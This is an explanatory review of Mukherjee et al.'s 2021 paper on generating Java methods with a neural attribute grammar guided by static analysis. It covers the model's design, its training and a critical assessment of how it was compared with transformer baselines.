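# Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis (Mukherjee et al., NeurIPS 2021)

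## What problem was the paper trying to solve?

In *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis*, Mukherjee, Wen and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to write whole Java methods with help from a static analyzer, a tool that works out facts about a program without running it. About 86 percent of its methods passed all of the paper's basic checks, compared with 68 percent for the best of four transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Newer systems have long since replaced all of the models compared.

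Neural networks of the time could often finish a line of code well, but they made elementary mistakes when asked for twenty lines. "Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis" investigates whether static analysis, which compilers have used for decades, could fix this problem.

### Java programs and what a compiler can check

A Java program consists of classes. A class groups data, held in fields (or class variables), with methods that operate on that data. A method's header gives its name, its parameters (the inputs it accepts) and the type of value it returns, and its body contains the statements that run when the method is called.

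Every variable in Java has a type. A `String` holds text, a `File` refers to a file on disk, and a `FileWriter` writes text to a file. All three types come from Java's standard library. A library's API is the set of operations it provides to programmers. A type can have subtypes, which Java accepts wherever it accepts the parent type. A variable also has a scope, the part of the program where its name can be used. The scope of a variable declared inside a pair of braces ends at the closing brace.

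Java's grammar is the set of rules that determines which sequences of symbols are syntactically valid Java. In the small grammar that Mukherjee and colleagues use as an illustration, a statement can be two statements in a row, a method call, or a declaration that creates a new object. Applying the rules one after another produces a syntax tree, with the whole method at the root and individual names and types at the leaves. Such grammars are context-free, which is an important limitation here because each rule applies regardless of what the rest of the tree contains. For example, the rule for a method call puts an expression before a dot and a method name after it, but doesn't require the variable in that expression to have been declared earlier.

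Compilers fill this gap with static analysis. A central product is the symbol table, which lists the variables in scope at a given point and their types. At the top of a method with a `File` parameter `f` and a `String` parameter `str`, the table has an entry for each parameter. After a line that declares a `FileWriter` called `var_0`, the table also has an entry for `var_0`.

A piece of code can fail to parse, parse but fail to compile, or compile but not do what the programmer wanted. The fragment `new FileWriter(f` doesn't parse because it lacks a closing bracket. `new FileWriter(g)` parses, but it doesn't compile if `g` hasn't been declared. `new FileWriter(str)` compiles because Java lets a programmer open a file by giving its name as text. But in a method that should write the text `str` into the file `f`, this line opens a file named after the text. The compiler can't detect this mistake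 because it has no information about what the programmer wanted. Mukherjee et al. aimed mostly to prevent the second kind of failure, where code parses but breaks other rules of the language.

### Filling in a missing method

Conditional program generation means generating a program from partial information about what someone wants. In the paper the missing program is the body of one method, and the partial information comes from the rest of its class. The running example looks like this, with comments added on the right:

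```java
public class FileUtil {
    String err;                        // a field
    public int read(File f) { ... }    // a finished method

    /* write lines to file */          // a note on the next method
    public void write(File f, String str) { ?? }   // the gap
}
```

The model receives a set of evidence about the class:

- the class name, `FileUtil`
- the type of the field `err`
- for finished methods such as `read`, the return type, the names and types of the parameters, and the sequence of API calls inside
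- for `write` itself, the name, the parameters and the comment

The model receives none of the body of `write`. It has to produce a complete and natural implementation from the words "write", "file" and "lines" and a few types.

The formal version of the problem comes from Murali, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation*. They assume that pairs of a label $X$ (the partial information) and a program $Prog$ come from an unknown distribution, and they look for a function $g$ that makes $g(X)$ functionally equivalent to $Prog$ as often as possible. Equivalence would naturally mean that two programs give the same output on every input, but no procedure can decide this for all pairs of programs in a language as rich as Java. Murali and colleagues therefore used indirect signs of equivalence, such as whether two programs have the same control structures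 and make the same API calls.

Mukherjee and colleagues restate the goal as finding the parameters $\theta$ of a distribution over programs that minimise the expected value of $\delta(P_\theta(Y \mid X), Y)$, where $Y$ is the original program and $\delta$ measures the distance between two programs. The distance is very large if either program breaks a rule of the language, for instance by using a variable before initializing it. Otherwise it reflects how much the two differ as text. The distance does not measure behaviour, so a correct method that does the job differently from the human original counts as distant from it. This limits what a good score can show.

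Accepting such a loose target, set by hints about names and types, let a model attempt real Java, with its thousands of types and API methods. Neural systems that worked from input-output examples had a much more precise target, but they had to associate a program's form with its behaviour. This is so hard that their designers kept to tiny languages. Murali and colleagues cite a system whose language had only integers and integer arrays as data, no loops or branches, and 15 library functions.

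### Why a whole method is harder than the next token

Most earlier work tested models on predicting the next token (word or symbol) of a program, with each prediction starting from correct code written by a person. But a model that writes a whole method has to build on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. If a method involves thirty choices and a model gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole method right only about 55 percent of the time.

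In real code the choices also depend on one another, often over long distances. Suppose the model begins `write` by declaring `var_0` and storing a new `FileWriter` in it. The declared type must be `FileWriter` or something compatible. The argument of the constructor (the operation that creates the object) should be a `File`, and the only one available is `f`, from the method's header. Several lines later, the call that writes the text must use `var_0`. Creating a `FileWriter` can also fail with an `IOException`, and since the header of `write` does not declare that exception, Java requires the body to catch it. If the model picks `FileWriter` without having opened a `try` block, the method will not compile.

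A model that predicts the next symbol well is not necessarily good at writing whole methods. CodeGPT, one of the transformers in the paper, was better than the model the paper proposes at the first task but worse at the second.

Mukherjee et al. thought the problem was that neural models of code treated programs as text, even though people build programs according to a semantics, the rules that give code its meaning. They accepted that a network could in principle learn those rules from raw code, given enough data, but expected this to be difficult in practice for a large general-purpose language.

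One programmer writes `new FileWriter(f)`, another `new FileWriter(logFile)`, and another `new FileWriter(target, true)`. The argument names differ, but the first argument has the same type in each line. The declaration that determines this type may be far away, in the method header or at the top of the class. Mukherjee et al. hypothesized that networks struggle to learn such patterns from syntax alone, while static analysis can compute the relevant long-distance facts "for free". If the network receives the symbol table with each line, the pattern is explicit, and they suggest that a few examples may be enough to learn it.

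The first part of this hypothesis is less certain than the second. It concerns the networks and training sets of 2021, so larger models or more data could undermine it without any flaw in the authors' reasoning. There is little to dispute about the second part, since compilers already compute types and scopes exactly. But the facts come "for free" only in the sense that the network doesn't have to learn them. Someone who knows the rules of Java has to write the analysis, and the authors wrote theirs for a subset of the language.

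### Where the idea came from

Two of the authors, Swarat Chaudhuri and Chris Jermaine, had also worked on the 2017 paper with Murali. The system in that paper, Bayou, handled the rules of Java outside its neural network. The network produced only a sketch, an outline that keeps a program's control flow, API calls and types but omits variable names. A separate search procedure then turned the sketch into code one call at a time, considering only variables of a suitable type at each step. Given only the API call `readLine`, Bayou could return a program that opened a file, read it line by line, closed it and handled the possible errors.

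Murali and colleagues tested whether the sketches mattered by training the same kind of network on complete syntax trees instead. The expected program (ignoring variable names) was among the top ten results in 59 percent of tests with sketches and 13 percent without them. This is fairly direct evidence that the low-level detail of code makes learning harder. The test was generous, though, because the labels listed API calls and types from the method the system had to produce. When the researchers supplied only a quarter of each label, the figures fell to 21 and 2 percent. The 2021 task includes no such hints.

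The 2021 paper takes its base model from Bayou. An encoder turns the evidence into a probability distribution over vectors that represent the programmer's intent, and a decoder generates a program from a vector drawn from that distribution. The 2021 paper removes the search procedure and lets the network choose the variables itself, using the analyzer's facts. The origin of the data is less clear. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Murali and colleagues for their Java files and report training on 1.57 million method bodies, but the 2017 paper describes only about 150,000 methods from some 1,500 Android apps. The larger collection presumably came later.

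The other line of work behind the paper began with a 2017 preprint on "neural attribute machines". These combined a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, with a logical component that represented the grammar of the language. The logical component added information to the network's input and contributed to a custom loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Matt Amodio helped with this initial exploration and is thanked in the NeurIPS paper. The later models kept the extra input and dropped the custom loss.

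By the end of 2020 the project had turned to neural attribute grammars, in which the symbols of a grammar carry computed facts such as the symbol table. In a NeurIPS workshop talk that year, *Neural Attribute Grammars for Semantics-Guided Program Generation*, Chaudhuri already argued that models trained on syntax often break the basic rules of a language. In February 2021 the group replaced the old preprint with a full account of the new system.

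The main experiment compared the model with a copy that did not receive the computed facts. Mukherjee et al. also trained a transformer from scratch on the same Java code, and it did very badly. Few of its outputs parsed, and the researchers described one sample as mostly gibberish. It is hard to conclude much about transformers from this, because the network had four layers, used a design borrowed from a system for summarizing code, and could handle at most 150 tokens, which is not much room for a Java class. The printed samples are also largely in lower case, as in `integer . parseint`, although Java is case-sensitive. The researchers suspected that a transformer with access to the computed facts would do better than their recurrent network.

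For the NeurIPS version, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced this baseline with transformers that other groups had already trained on large collections of code: two sizes of GPT-Neo, CodeGPT, and OpenAI's Codex. Some of these may have been late additions, because the abstract on the conference website claims an improvement over "a state-of-the-art transformer", while the abstract in the paper uses the plural. The new baselines were far stronger than the old one, but they also differed from Mukherjee and colleagues' model in size, training data and form of input. The new comparison, unlike the one with the stripped-down copy, therefore could not isolate the effect of static analysis.

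## How does the model use static analysis while it writes a method?

Mukherjee and colleagues call their model a neurosymbolic attribute grammar (NSG). It writes a method by growing a syntax tree from the top, one grammar rule at a time. Before each choice, an analyzer computes facts about the code so far, such as which variables are in scope, and the neural network receives these facts as extra input. The network usually picks a rule that fits the facts, because the rules in its training examples nearly always did, but it can pick one that doesn't.

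### Attribute grammars

Donald Knuth introduced attribute grammars in 1968 to add meaning to context-free grammars. An attribute grammar attaches values, called attributes, to the grammar's symbols. Each rule has equations that compute the attributes of its symbols from one another. Each equation involves only a node and its close relatives in the syntax tree, but a chain of equations can pass information from the method header to the last line of the body.

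Inherited attributes, marked ↓, carry information down the tree from a parent to its children, and synthesized attributes, marked ↑, carry it back up to the parent, which can then pass it to the next child. The symbol table needs both kinds because each statement receives a table of the variables that exist before it, `symTab↓`, and returns a table of those that exist after it, `symTabOut↑`.

Consider the rule that turns one statement into two, "Stmt → Stmt ; Stmt". If the parent is number 0 and the children are 1 and 2, the equations are:

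$$\text{Stmt}_1.\text{symTab}{\downarrow} := \text{Stmt}_0.\text{symTab}{\downarrow}$$
$$\text{Stmt}_2.\text{symTab}{\downarrow} := \text{Stmt}_1.\text{symTabOut}{\uparrow}$$
$$\text{Stmt}_0.\text{symTabOut}{\uparrow} := \text{Stmt}_2.\text{symTabOut}{\uparrow}$$

The first statement starts with the parent's table, the second starts with the table that the first one returned, and the parent returns the table from the second. A method call returns its table unchanged. A declaration adds an entry that links the new variable's name to its type:

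$$\text{Stmt}.\text{symTabOut}{\uparrow} := \text{Stmt}.\text{symTab}{\downarrow} + (\text{Var.name}{\uparrow} \mapsto \text{DeclType.type}{\uparrow})$$

A compiler can evaluate such equations on a finished tree, but a generator has only part of a tree, so its equations can't depend on code that doesn't exist yet. *Neural Attribute Machines for Program Generation* (Amodio, Chaudhuri and Reps, 2017) therefore used L-attributed grammars, and the 2021 model does too. For a rule $X_0 \to X_1 \dots X_k$ in such a grammar, the inherited attributes of $X_i$ depend only on the inherited attributes of $X_0$ and the synthesized attributes of $X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}$. A generator that works top-down and left to right already has all of these when it reaches $X_i$.

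The analyzer can't report facts that depend on code the model hasn't written yet. For example, when the model declares a variable, the analyzer can't report whether later code will use it. It can only track which variables the code hasn't used so far.

The model doesn't have to generate code in the order it appears in the text. In `var_0.write(str)`, the variable comes first, but the type it needs depends on the method. The grammar therefore expands `write` before `var_0` and puts them in the right order afterwards.

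### From evidence to a latent vector

Like Bayou, the model works in two stages. It encodes the evidence $X$ as a vector $Z$ that represents the programmer's intent, and then generates a program $Y$ from $Z$. The vector is "latent" because the training data never shows it. The probability of a program averages over all its possible values:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \int P(Z \mid X)\, P(Y \mid Z)\, dZ$$

The model has a separate small encoder for each of seven kinds of evidence. The paper's description of the task includes the API calls inside finished methods, but according to its appendix, the model takes only their headers. The encoder for names first splits each name into words, so `FileUtil` becomes "file" and "util". Comments go through an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that maintains an internal state.

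The encodings then have to become one distribution over $Z$. The model assumes that $Z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, and that each encoding is a noisy reading of $Z$. Write $f_j(X_{j,k})$ for the encoding of the $k$-th item of evidence of kind $j$, $\sigma_j^2$ for the noise in that kind of evidence, and $|X_j|$ for the number of items. Bayes' rule then gives

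$$P(Z \mid X) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(Z \;\middle|\; \frac{\sum_{j,k} \sigma_j^{-2} f_j(X_{j,k})}{1 + \sum_j |X_j|\,\sigma_j^{-2}},\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j |X_j|\,\sigma_j^{-2}}\, \mathbf{I}\right)$$

Suppose that $Z$ has one dimension and there is one kind of evidence, with variance 1 and two items whose encodings are 2 and 4. Then $Z$ has mean $(2 + 4)/(1 + 2) = 2$ and variance $1/3$. The mean is lower than the encodings' average of 3 because the prior assumption that $Z$ is near 0 acts like a third item with encoding 0. If the evidence were noisier, with variance 4, the mean of $Z$ would fall to 1 and its variance would rise to $2/3$.

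This formula comes from the system of Murali and colleagues, which learns the $\sigma_j$ along with its other parameters, so the model can give more weight to the more informative kinds of evidence. Missing evidence drops out of the sums, which helps when a programmer has only just begun a class.

The derivation requires each encoder to be one-to-one and to cover the whole space of vectors. Ordinary neural networks don't satisfy this, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge. They used the formula anyway and reported that the prior still helped to regularize the model (keep it from fitting the training data too closely). The formula is better understood as a reasonable encoder design than as an exact statement of what the evidence implies.

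### Choosing the rules

In the second stage, the model chooses a rule for each symbol $S_i$ that it has to expand. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

$$P(Y \mid Z) = \prod_i P(\text{rule}_i \mid \text{rule}_1, \dots, \text{rule}_{i-1},\; A(S_i){\downarrow},\; Z)$$

Here $A(S_i){\downarrow}$ is the set of inherited attributes of $S_i$. This term is the paper's main addition. Without it, the network would have to infer which variables are in scope from the earlier rules.

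The algorithm is a recursive procedure that takes a symbol $S$, the inherited attributes of $S$, the list of choices so far, and $Z$.

1. If $S$ is a terminal symbol, which has no further expansion, add it to the list and return.
2. Otherwise, sample a rule for $S$ from the network's distribution and add the choice to the list.
3. Take the symbols on the right-hand side of the rule from left to right. For each one, compute its inherited attributes from those of $S$ and from the synthesized attributes of the siblings to its left. Then run the whole procedure on that symbol.
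4. Once all of them are complete, compute the synthesized attributes of $S$ and return them to its parent.

The network acts only in the second step. The other steps are ordinary computation, which helps when the model has to build on its own mistakes. If the model declares `var_0` with an unsuitable type, the symbol table contains the type it wrote. The mistake remains, but later choices can take it into account correctly.

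### Generating the `write` method

Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the `write` method and a small grammar. A Java compiler first processes the header and builds the starting symbol table:

`{ f ↦ File, str ↦ String }`

(The full model would also include the field `err`, which the example leaves out.) Generation then goes as follows:

1. The model expands the start of the method into two statements, "Stmt ; Stmt".
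2. For the first statement it can choose a method call or a declaration. The list of earlier choices shows that this is the first line of the body, where declarations are common, so it chooses "DeclType Var = new NewType (ArgList)".
3. It has to choose a declared type. $Z$ encodes the method's name and comment, which make `FileWriter` likely. The type goes up the tree as a synthesized attribute.
4. It names the variable `var_0`.
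5. It has to choose the type of object to construct. The declared type, `FileWriter`, comes down as an inherited attribute. In the training data the constructed type was always the declared type or a subtype of it, so the model very probably chooses `FileWriter` again.
6. It has to choose the constructor's argument. One attribute, `typeList↓`, contains the required type, `File`. Another, `symTab↓`, shows that `f` is a `File` and `str` is a `String`. The model chooses `f`.

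The declaration is now complete, and its equation adds the new variable to the table:

`{ f ↦ File, str ↦ String, var_0 ↦ FileWriter }`

The second statement receives this table. It contains a `FileWriter` and a `String`, and the method's name is "write", so a call to the `write` method of `FileWriter` is a likely choice. The model attaches the call to `var_0` and passes `str` as the argument:

```java
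FileWriter var_0 = new FileWriter(f);
var_0.write(str);
```

In the sixth step, the network uses a pattern it has learned from many examples. When `typeList↓` contains a certain type, the argument is usually a variable listed in the table with that type. The step resembles a lookup, but no code searches the table for a `File`.

These two lines wouldn't compile as the whole body because nothing catches the possible `IOException`. The full grammar has a rule for `try` and `catch`, and the trained model's completion does catch the exception. It also reuses the name `var_0` for the exception, which Java allows because the first `var_0` exists only inside the `try` block. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this reuse to the scope information in the symbol table. Their printed equations don't quite support that explanation, because they give the `catch` block the table from the end of the `try`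 block, while Java's rules require the table from before it. The implementation may differ from the printed grammar.

A more practical flaw is that the completion never closes the writer. A `FileWriter` buffers text until the program flushes or closes it, so a short string might never reach the file. None of the attributes records whether a file is still open.

### The attributes and the checks they serve

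The full model has an attribute for almost every static check in the paper's evaluation.

| Attribute | What it records | Static check |
|---|---|---|
| `symTab` | Variables in scope, with their types | Every variable, parameter and field exists; also helps with all the type checks |
| `isInitialized` | Which declared objects have a value | No use of uninitialized objects |
| `exprType` | The type of object that a method call needs | The object has that method |
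| `retType` | The type that a call returns | The result fits the variable that stores it |
| `typeList` | The types that a call takes as arguments | The arguments have the right types |
| `methodRetType` | The return type in the method's header | The returned value has that type |
| `retStmtGenerated` | Whether the code has a return statement yet | A return statement exists |
| `isUsed` | Which variables the code has used | No variable goes unused |

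Another attribute describes the class's other methods so that the model can call them. A further attribute tracks the use of iterators (objects that step through a collection), but the NeurIPS paper has no check for iterator use. The remaining check, that the code parses, needs no attribute because the model can only apply rules of the grammar.

The attributes closely match the checks by design. Mukherjee and colleagues decided which attributes to include by imagining that they were writing a checker. If Java requires two values to agree, the grammar should provide both where the model makes the relevant choice. For an argument, those values are the required type and the types of the available variables.

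### The network and its training

The network needs numbers as input, so the symbol table becomes a matrix with a row for each type and a column for each variable. A 1 means that the variable is in scope and has that type. After the declaration in `write`, the relevant part looks like this:

| | `f` | `str` | `var_0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `File` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `String` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `FileWriter` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

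Before the declaration, the last column contained only zeros. The other attributes are vectors of numbers or simple yes/no flags.

The model uses several LSTMs to make six kinds of choice: the next program block (such as a loop or a `try` statement), a type, a constructor, an API call, a variable, and a call to another method of the class. Each kind has its own vocabulary and decoder, except that variables have four decoders, depending on whether the code is declaring the variable, returning it, passing it as an argument or calling a method on it. All the decoders share one recurrent state, which summarizes the unfinished program. Each also receives $Z$ and the attributes relevant to its choice.

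For training, a compiler labels every node in the syntax tree of each human-written method with the correct attributes. Each node is a training example in which the network predicts the rule at that node from the earlier rules, the attributes and the evidence. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct choice, summed over the kinds of choice.

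The integral over $Z$ is hard to compute, so training uses a simpler quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P(Z \mid X)}[P(Y \mid Z)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P(Z \mid X)}[\log P(Y \mid Z)]$$

The training program draws a random $Z$ for each example and adjusts the parameters to raise the right-hand side, which trains the encoders and decoders together. The network has 63 million parameters, and training on the 1.57 million method bodies took about 72 hours on one GPU.

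Finding the most probable program would take too long, so the model uses beam search. It keeps a few of the most probable partial programs and extends them in parallel, ending with ten candidate methods. Each candidate has its own attributes, because different choices lead to different symbol tables.

### What the grammar leaves out

The model's grammar limits it to a subset of Java with declarations, object construction, method calls, `return`, `if`, `while` and `try`. The published grammar has no rules for arithmetic or for comparisons such as `i < 10`, and the condition of an `if` or `while` must be a method call.

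The vocabulary is also limited to about 8,000 types and 27,000 method calls from the JDK, Java's standard development kit. Apart from these, the model can call only methods of the same class, so it can't use other libraries. The grammar has ten slots each for parameters, fields and methods of the class, and no class in the data needed more. The researchers assigned each variable or method to a random slot of the matching kind, presumably so that the network wouldn't attach a meaning to the slot's number.

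A drawback of numbered slots is that two variables of the same type look alike in the symbol table. In one published sample, the model had to write a method that takes a message and a key, both of type `String`, and decrypts the message. Its code searched one of these strings for that same string, which is type-correct but pointless.

The model writes the placeholder `ARG` instead of literal values, which it leaves to the programmer. The paper describes `ARG` as a string literal, but in the samples it also replaces integers and an icon object. This makes the generated methods less complete than they seem. It could also make them more likely to pass a type check, since a placeholder labelled with the required type fits whatever the missing value should have been.

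### Why the facts guide the model but do not constrain it

Mukherjee and colleagues describe their method as weak supervision, meaning that the network takes the analyzer's facts as input but can still produce code that contradicts them. The term usually refers to training with noisy or indirect labels.

An alternative is to make the rules binding. *Syntax-Directed Variational Autoencoder for Structured Data* (Dai, Tian et al., 2018) does this for molecules and for programs in a subset of Python. One of its examples uses a text notation for molecules in which a ring of atoms needs matching labels at the two places where it closes. A generator that works from the top down has to handle this requirement before either label exists. The model first predicts whether there will be a ring. If so, it requires the first atom to have a label and, after choosing that label, requires the other atom to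 have the same one. It gives zero probability to choices that would break the rule.

This works well when the generator can always satisfy the rules, but Mukherjee and colleagues object that in more complex grammars it may not be able to. Suppose a model has chosen a call that needs a `Socket` (a network connection), and no `Socket` is in scope. If the rule is binding, there is no legal argument, and the generator has to backtrack or discard the program. Bayou had an extreme form of this problem, because if its network produced a sketch that no valid program could satisfy, the search for one would never end. The new model never backtracks or rejects a candidate, which keeps generation fast and simple.

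A second reason to use static analysis as guidance rather than as a binding rule is that an analyzer can be wrong. The grammar in the appendix includes an attribute, `valid`, that checks whether a piece of code obeys the rules. For a declaration, it requires the declared type and the constructed type to have the same name. Java also accepts `Writer w = new FileWriter(f)`, because `FileWriter` is a subtype of `Writer`, so enforcing `valid` would forbid a correct line. An imperfect analysis does less harm as guidance, although the model's performance can still drop sharply if an important attribute is missing.

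The 2017 experiments by Amodio and colleagues suggest that guidance can help a lot. They trained networks on 1,500 simple C programs and had each one generate 1,000 programs. With no help, 187 declared every variable before using it. A penalty for illegal choices during training raised this to 203, while showing the network which variables existed raised it to 532. For a rule about types, the figures were 116, 177 and 665. Giving the network facts helped much more than the penalty did, but even with both, at least a third of the programs still broke the rule.

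Static analysis guides the model but doesn't guarantee that the code it writes is valid. One of the model's published samples, a method that removes items from a list, constructs a plain `Object` from a string and an icon. Java has no such constructor, so the method can't compile.

The case against binding rules is also weaker for some rules. A model could block variables of the wrong type only when one of the right type is in scope, which would avoid many errors without leading to a dead end. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens as a language model writes, later used binding rules. A user could also run a checker on the ten finished candidates and discard the invalid ones without changing the network.

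## Did it beat the transformers, and was the comparison fair?

The NSG beat all four transformers on the paper's main measures. More of its methods passed all the static checks, and its methods resembled the human originals more closely. But the comparison was uneven in both directions. The NSG received many of the facts the checks depended on, while the transformers had more parameters and a fuller view of the class. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't run the generated code against tests, so their results don't show which model wrote the most working methods.

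### The test and the models

For each test, the researchers took a Java class, removed the body of a randomly chosen method and had each model write it again from the method's header and the rest of the class. They compared the NSG with six other models:

- GPT-Neo in two sizes, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Both had learned from the Pile, an 800 GB collection of English text and open-source code.
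- CodeGPT, with 125 million parameters, which had learned from 1.1 million Python functions and 1.6 million Java methods.
- Codex, OpenAI's model with 12 billion parameters.
- GNN2NAG, a graph neural network that also uses an attribute grammar but learns the attributes from data instead of computing them. The researchers built their own version, because the original design relied on information that this task doesn't provide.
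- The conditional neural grammar (CNG), a copy of the NSG trained without the attributes.

The researchers trained GPT-Neo and CodeGPT further on their Java data. They had no access to Codex's weights, so they used it "zero-shot", without training it for the task. This may have put Codex at a serious disadvantage. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes a version of Codex trained on 159 GB of Python files, and Mukherjee et al. don't specify whether the version they used was also trained on Java.

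### Static checks

All figures are percentages. Most individual check scores are averaged over uses rather than methods, so a method that uses five variables and has declared four of them scores 80 percent for declared variables. The figure for passing all checks counts only methods that satisfy every check.

| Check | NSG | CNG | GNN2NAG | CodeGPT | Codex | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
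| No undeclared variables | 99.82 | 19.78 | 47.44 | 90.94 | 88.62 | 90.36 | 89.87 |
| No uninitialized objects | 99.01 | 21.56 | 21.20 | 94.37 | 90.82 | 91.73 | 93.90 |
| Object has the called method | 97.53 | 12.23 | 21.43 | 97.84 | 98.35 | 98.09 | 98.36 |
| Call's result has the right type | 98.01 | 16.40 | 23.86 | 97.83 | 98.53 | 98.01 | 97.38 |
| Arguments have the right type | 97.96 | 16.09 | 9.27 | 88.71 | 92.28 | 86.36 | 87.03 |
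| Returned value has the right type | 90.97 | 9.51 | 12.34 | 85.23 | 88.13 | 85.09 | 84.05 |
| Return statement exists | 97.10 | 99.92 | 94.02 | 99.57 | 98.44 | 99.80 | 99.61 |
| No unused variables | 93.84 | 24.29 | 20.95 | 97.64 | 96.82 | 96.46 | 96.42 |
| Code parses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.08 | 96.41 | 98.13 | 98.18 |
| **Passes all checks** | 86.41 | 12.87 | 17.34 | 67.73 | 47.49 | 64.88 | 65.26 |

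The NSG's lead was largest in choosing variables and arguments, where the symbol table is most useful. All four transformers did better than the NSG on three other checks: unused variables, the existence of a return statement, and whether an object has the called method. The NSG had an attribute for each of these, so giving it the relevant information did not guarantee that it would use it well. The transformers also tended to write short methods, which have fewer variables to leave unused.

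A single mistake fails a whole method, so modest leads on individual checks can become a large lead overall. This may also explain why Codex did better than CodeGPT on all four type checks but 20 points worse on passing every check. If Codex wrote longer methods, it had more chances to make a mistake, but Mukherjee et al. don't report the lengths. They also don't give the number of test methods or any margins of error.

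### Resemblance to the original code

The researchers measured fidelity by comparing ten generated method bodies per test with the human-written original and keeping the best score on each measure. Three measures give partial credit using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The items are API calls, possible sequences of API calls, or paths from the root of the syntax tree to its leaves. An exact match requires the same syntax tree, except that references to objects may differ.

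| Measure (%) | NSG | CNG | GNN2NAG | CodeGPT | Codex | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | 53 | 22 | 3 | 36 | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| Sequences of API calls | 42 | 18 | 0.3 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 17 |
| Syntax-tree paths | 39 | 17 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Exact match | 26 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 12 |

Mukherjee et al. found this result more intriguing than the static checks, because the attributes don't directly specify what the original method did. But each score is the best of ten suggestions, so a user who looked only at the first would presumably have found fewer matches. The exact match also ignores object references, so a method that uses the wrong variable could count as a match.

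The path scores look odd because they are identical to the exact-match scores for every transformer, both here and in two further experiments that gave the models less evidence. Path scores give partial credit, so they should be higher, as they are for the NSG and the CNG. Unless every method the transformers generated was either perfect or entirely unlike the original, the researchers must have scored the transformers differently from the NSG and the CNG. I'd therefore give the exact-match gap (26 against 15) more weight than the path gap (39 against 15).

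The ranking changed when the models were given correct code and had to predict only the next symbol. CodeGPT was right 89 percent of the time, GNN2NAG 81 percent, the NSG 74 percent and the CNG 54 percent. High accuracy on this task does not guarantee that a model can write whole methods correctly, since only 17 percent of those GNN2NAG generated passed all checks.

### How much did static analysis contribute?

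The comparison with the CNG, which lacks the attributes, is the most direct test of their effect. Without them, the share of methods that passed all checks fell from 86 to 13 percent, and exact matches fell from 26 to 6 percent. In next-symbol prediction, accuracy fell most for variables, from 92 to 53 percent.

The attributes were essential to this model, but the comparison probably exaggerates how hard it is to learn Java's rules from ordinary code. The symbol table shows which of the ten randomly assigned slots hold parameters, but the evidence, as the paper describes it, doesn't. The CNG may therefore have had no information showing that a method's only parameter was in slot 9, for example. Random guessing would pick the right slot 10 percent of the time, and the CNG's uses of parameters were valid 11 percent of the time (13 percent for fields).

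The transformers could read variable names in the code, and about 90 percent of their variable uses were valid without an analyzer. So the CNG's failure shows that the NSG needed its symbol table, but it's weak evidence that other networks would need one.

Mukherjee et al. also trained an NSG without the attributes for the method's declared return type and the presence of a return statement. With half of the evidence available, the share of returned values with the right type fell from 92 to 77 percent, compared with 8 percent for the CNG. The researchers credit the symbol table for most of the remaining accuracy and suggest that a small core of attributes may be enough. The evidence already includes the return type from the method's header, which may also help explain the result.

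Finally, they simulated an analyzer that fails while the model is writing:

- Without the return types of API calls, the share of call results with the right type fell from 98.01 to 18.16 percent. Valid uses of variables fell from 99.82 to 72.48 percent, and exact matches from 26 to 10 percent.
- Without the method's own return type, the share of returned values with the right type fell from 91 to 77 percent, but the other checks were unaffected.
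- Without the record of used variables, the score for unused variables fell from 94 to 91 percent.

The first failure would have eliminated the NSG's lead in exact matches. The model had been trained only with accurate attributes. This matters in practice because unfinished classes often refer to code that doesn't exist yet.

### Was the comparison fair?

The transformers had several advantages. The larger GPT-Neo had about 20 times as many parameters as the NSG, and Codex had about 190 times as many. Fine-tuning the transformers took about four days on 16 GPUs, on top of their original training, while the NSG trained for three days on one GPU. The transformers also received the bodies of the other methods in the class, while the NSG received only their headers. The transformers did quite poorly when given only headers. Some transformers may also have been trained on the test methods, since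 their original training data included public code.

The NSG had advantages more directly related to the scores. Its attributes closely matched the checks, and its grammar guaranteed that its code would parse. It wrote only a subset of Java, with placeholders instead of literal values, while the transformers could use the whole language and could make more kinds of mistakes.

The researchers explain the transformers' weakness partly by saying they were designed to predict the next token. I don't find this very convincing, because the NSG was also trained to predict one choice at a time from correct earlier code. Differences in input and output seem more important.

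CodeGPT is probably the fairest comparison of the four. It had only twice as many parameters as the NSG, was already pretrained on Java, and was fine-tuned on the same dataset. The NSG's 19-point lead over it is good evidence that a small model with an analyzer can avoid many basic errors that a somewhat larger model makes without one. The lead doesn't show that the NSG was a better design than a transformer given the same facts from the analyzer, because the researchers didn't test one.

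They also didn't try the simplest use of an analyzer, which is to check the transformers' finished methods and discard those that fail. About two thirds of CodeGPT's methods passed all checks, so a user who generated ten would probably have had several valid ones to choose from. In an earlier account of the project, Chaudhuri and the other researchers called such filtering "often inefficient", but the inefficiency might have been acceptable for methods this short.

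### Results with less evidence

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with each piece of evidence having a 50 or 25 percent chance of being available, to imitate a class that a programmer has only partly written. The NSG's overall pass rate was 86.00 percent at the 50 percent setting and 79.17 percent at the 25 percent setting, compared with 67.73 and 65.26 percent for the best transformer.

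These results call for caution because the transformers' scores barely change between the full-evidence and half-evidence tables of static checks. Each table has 48 figures for the transformers, and 46 of them are identical to two decimal places. One exception is CodeGPT's score for undeclared variables, which falls from 90.94 to 90.34 percent, although its combined score for variable errors stays at 91.32. New sets of generated methods would hardly ever agree this closely.

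The CNG's scores have a similar problem. Its static-check scores are all the same whether it gets a quarter of the evidence or all of it. With half of the evidence, it did worse on nearly every individual check, yet its overall pass rate almost doubled to 24.28 percent.

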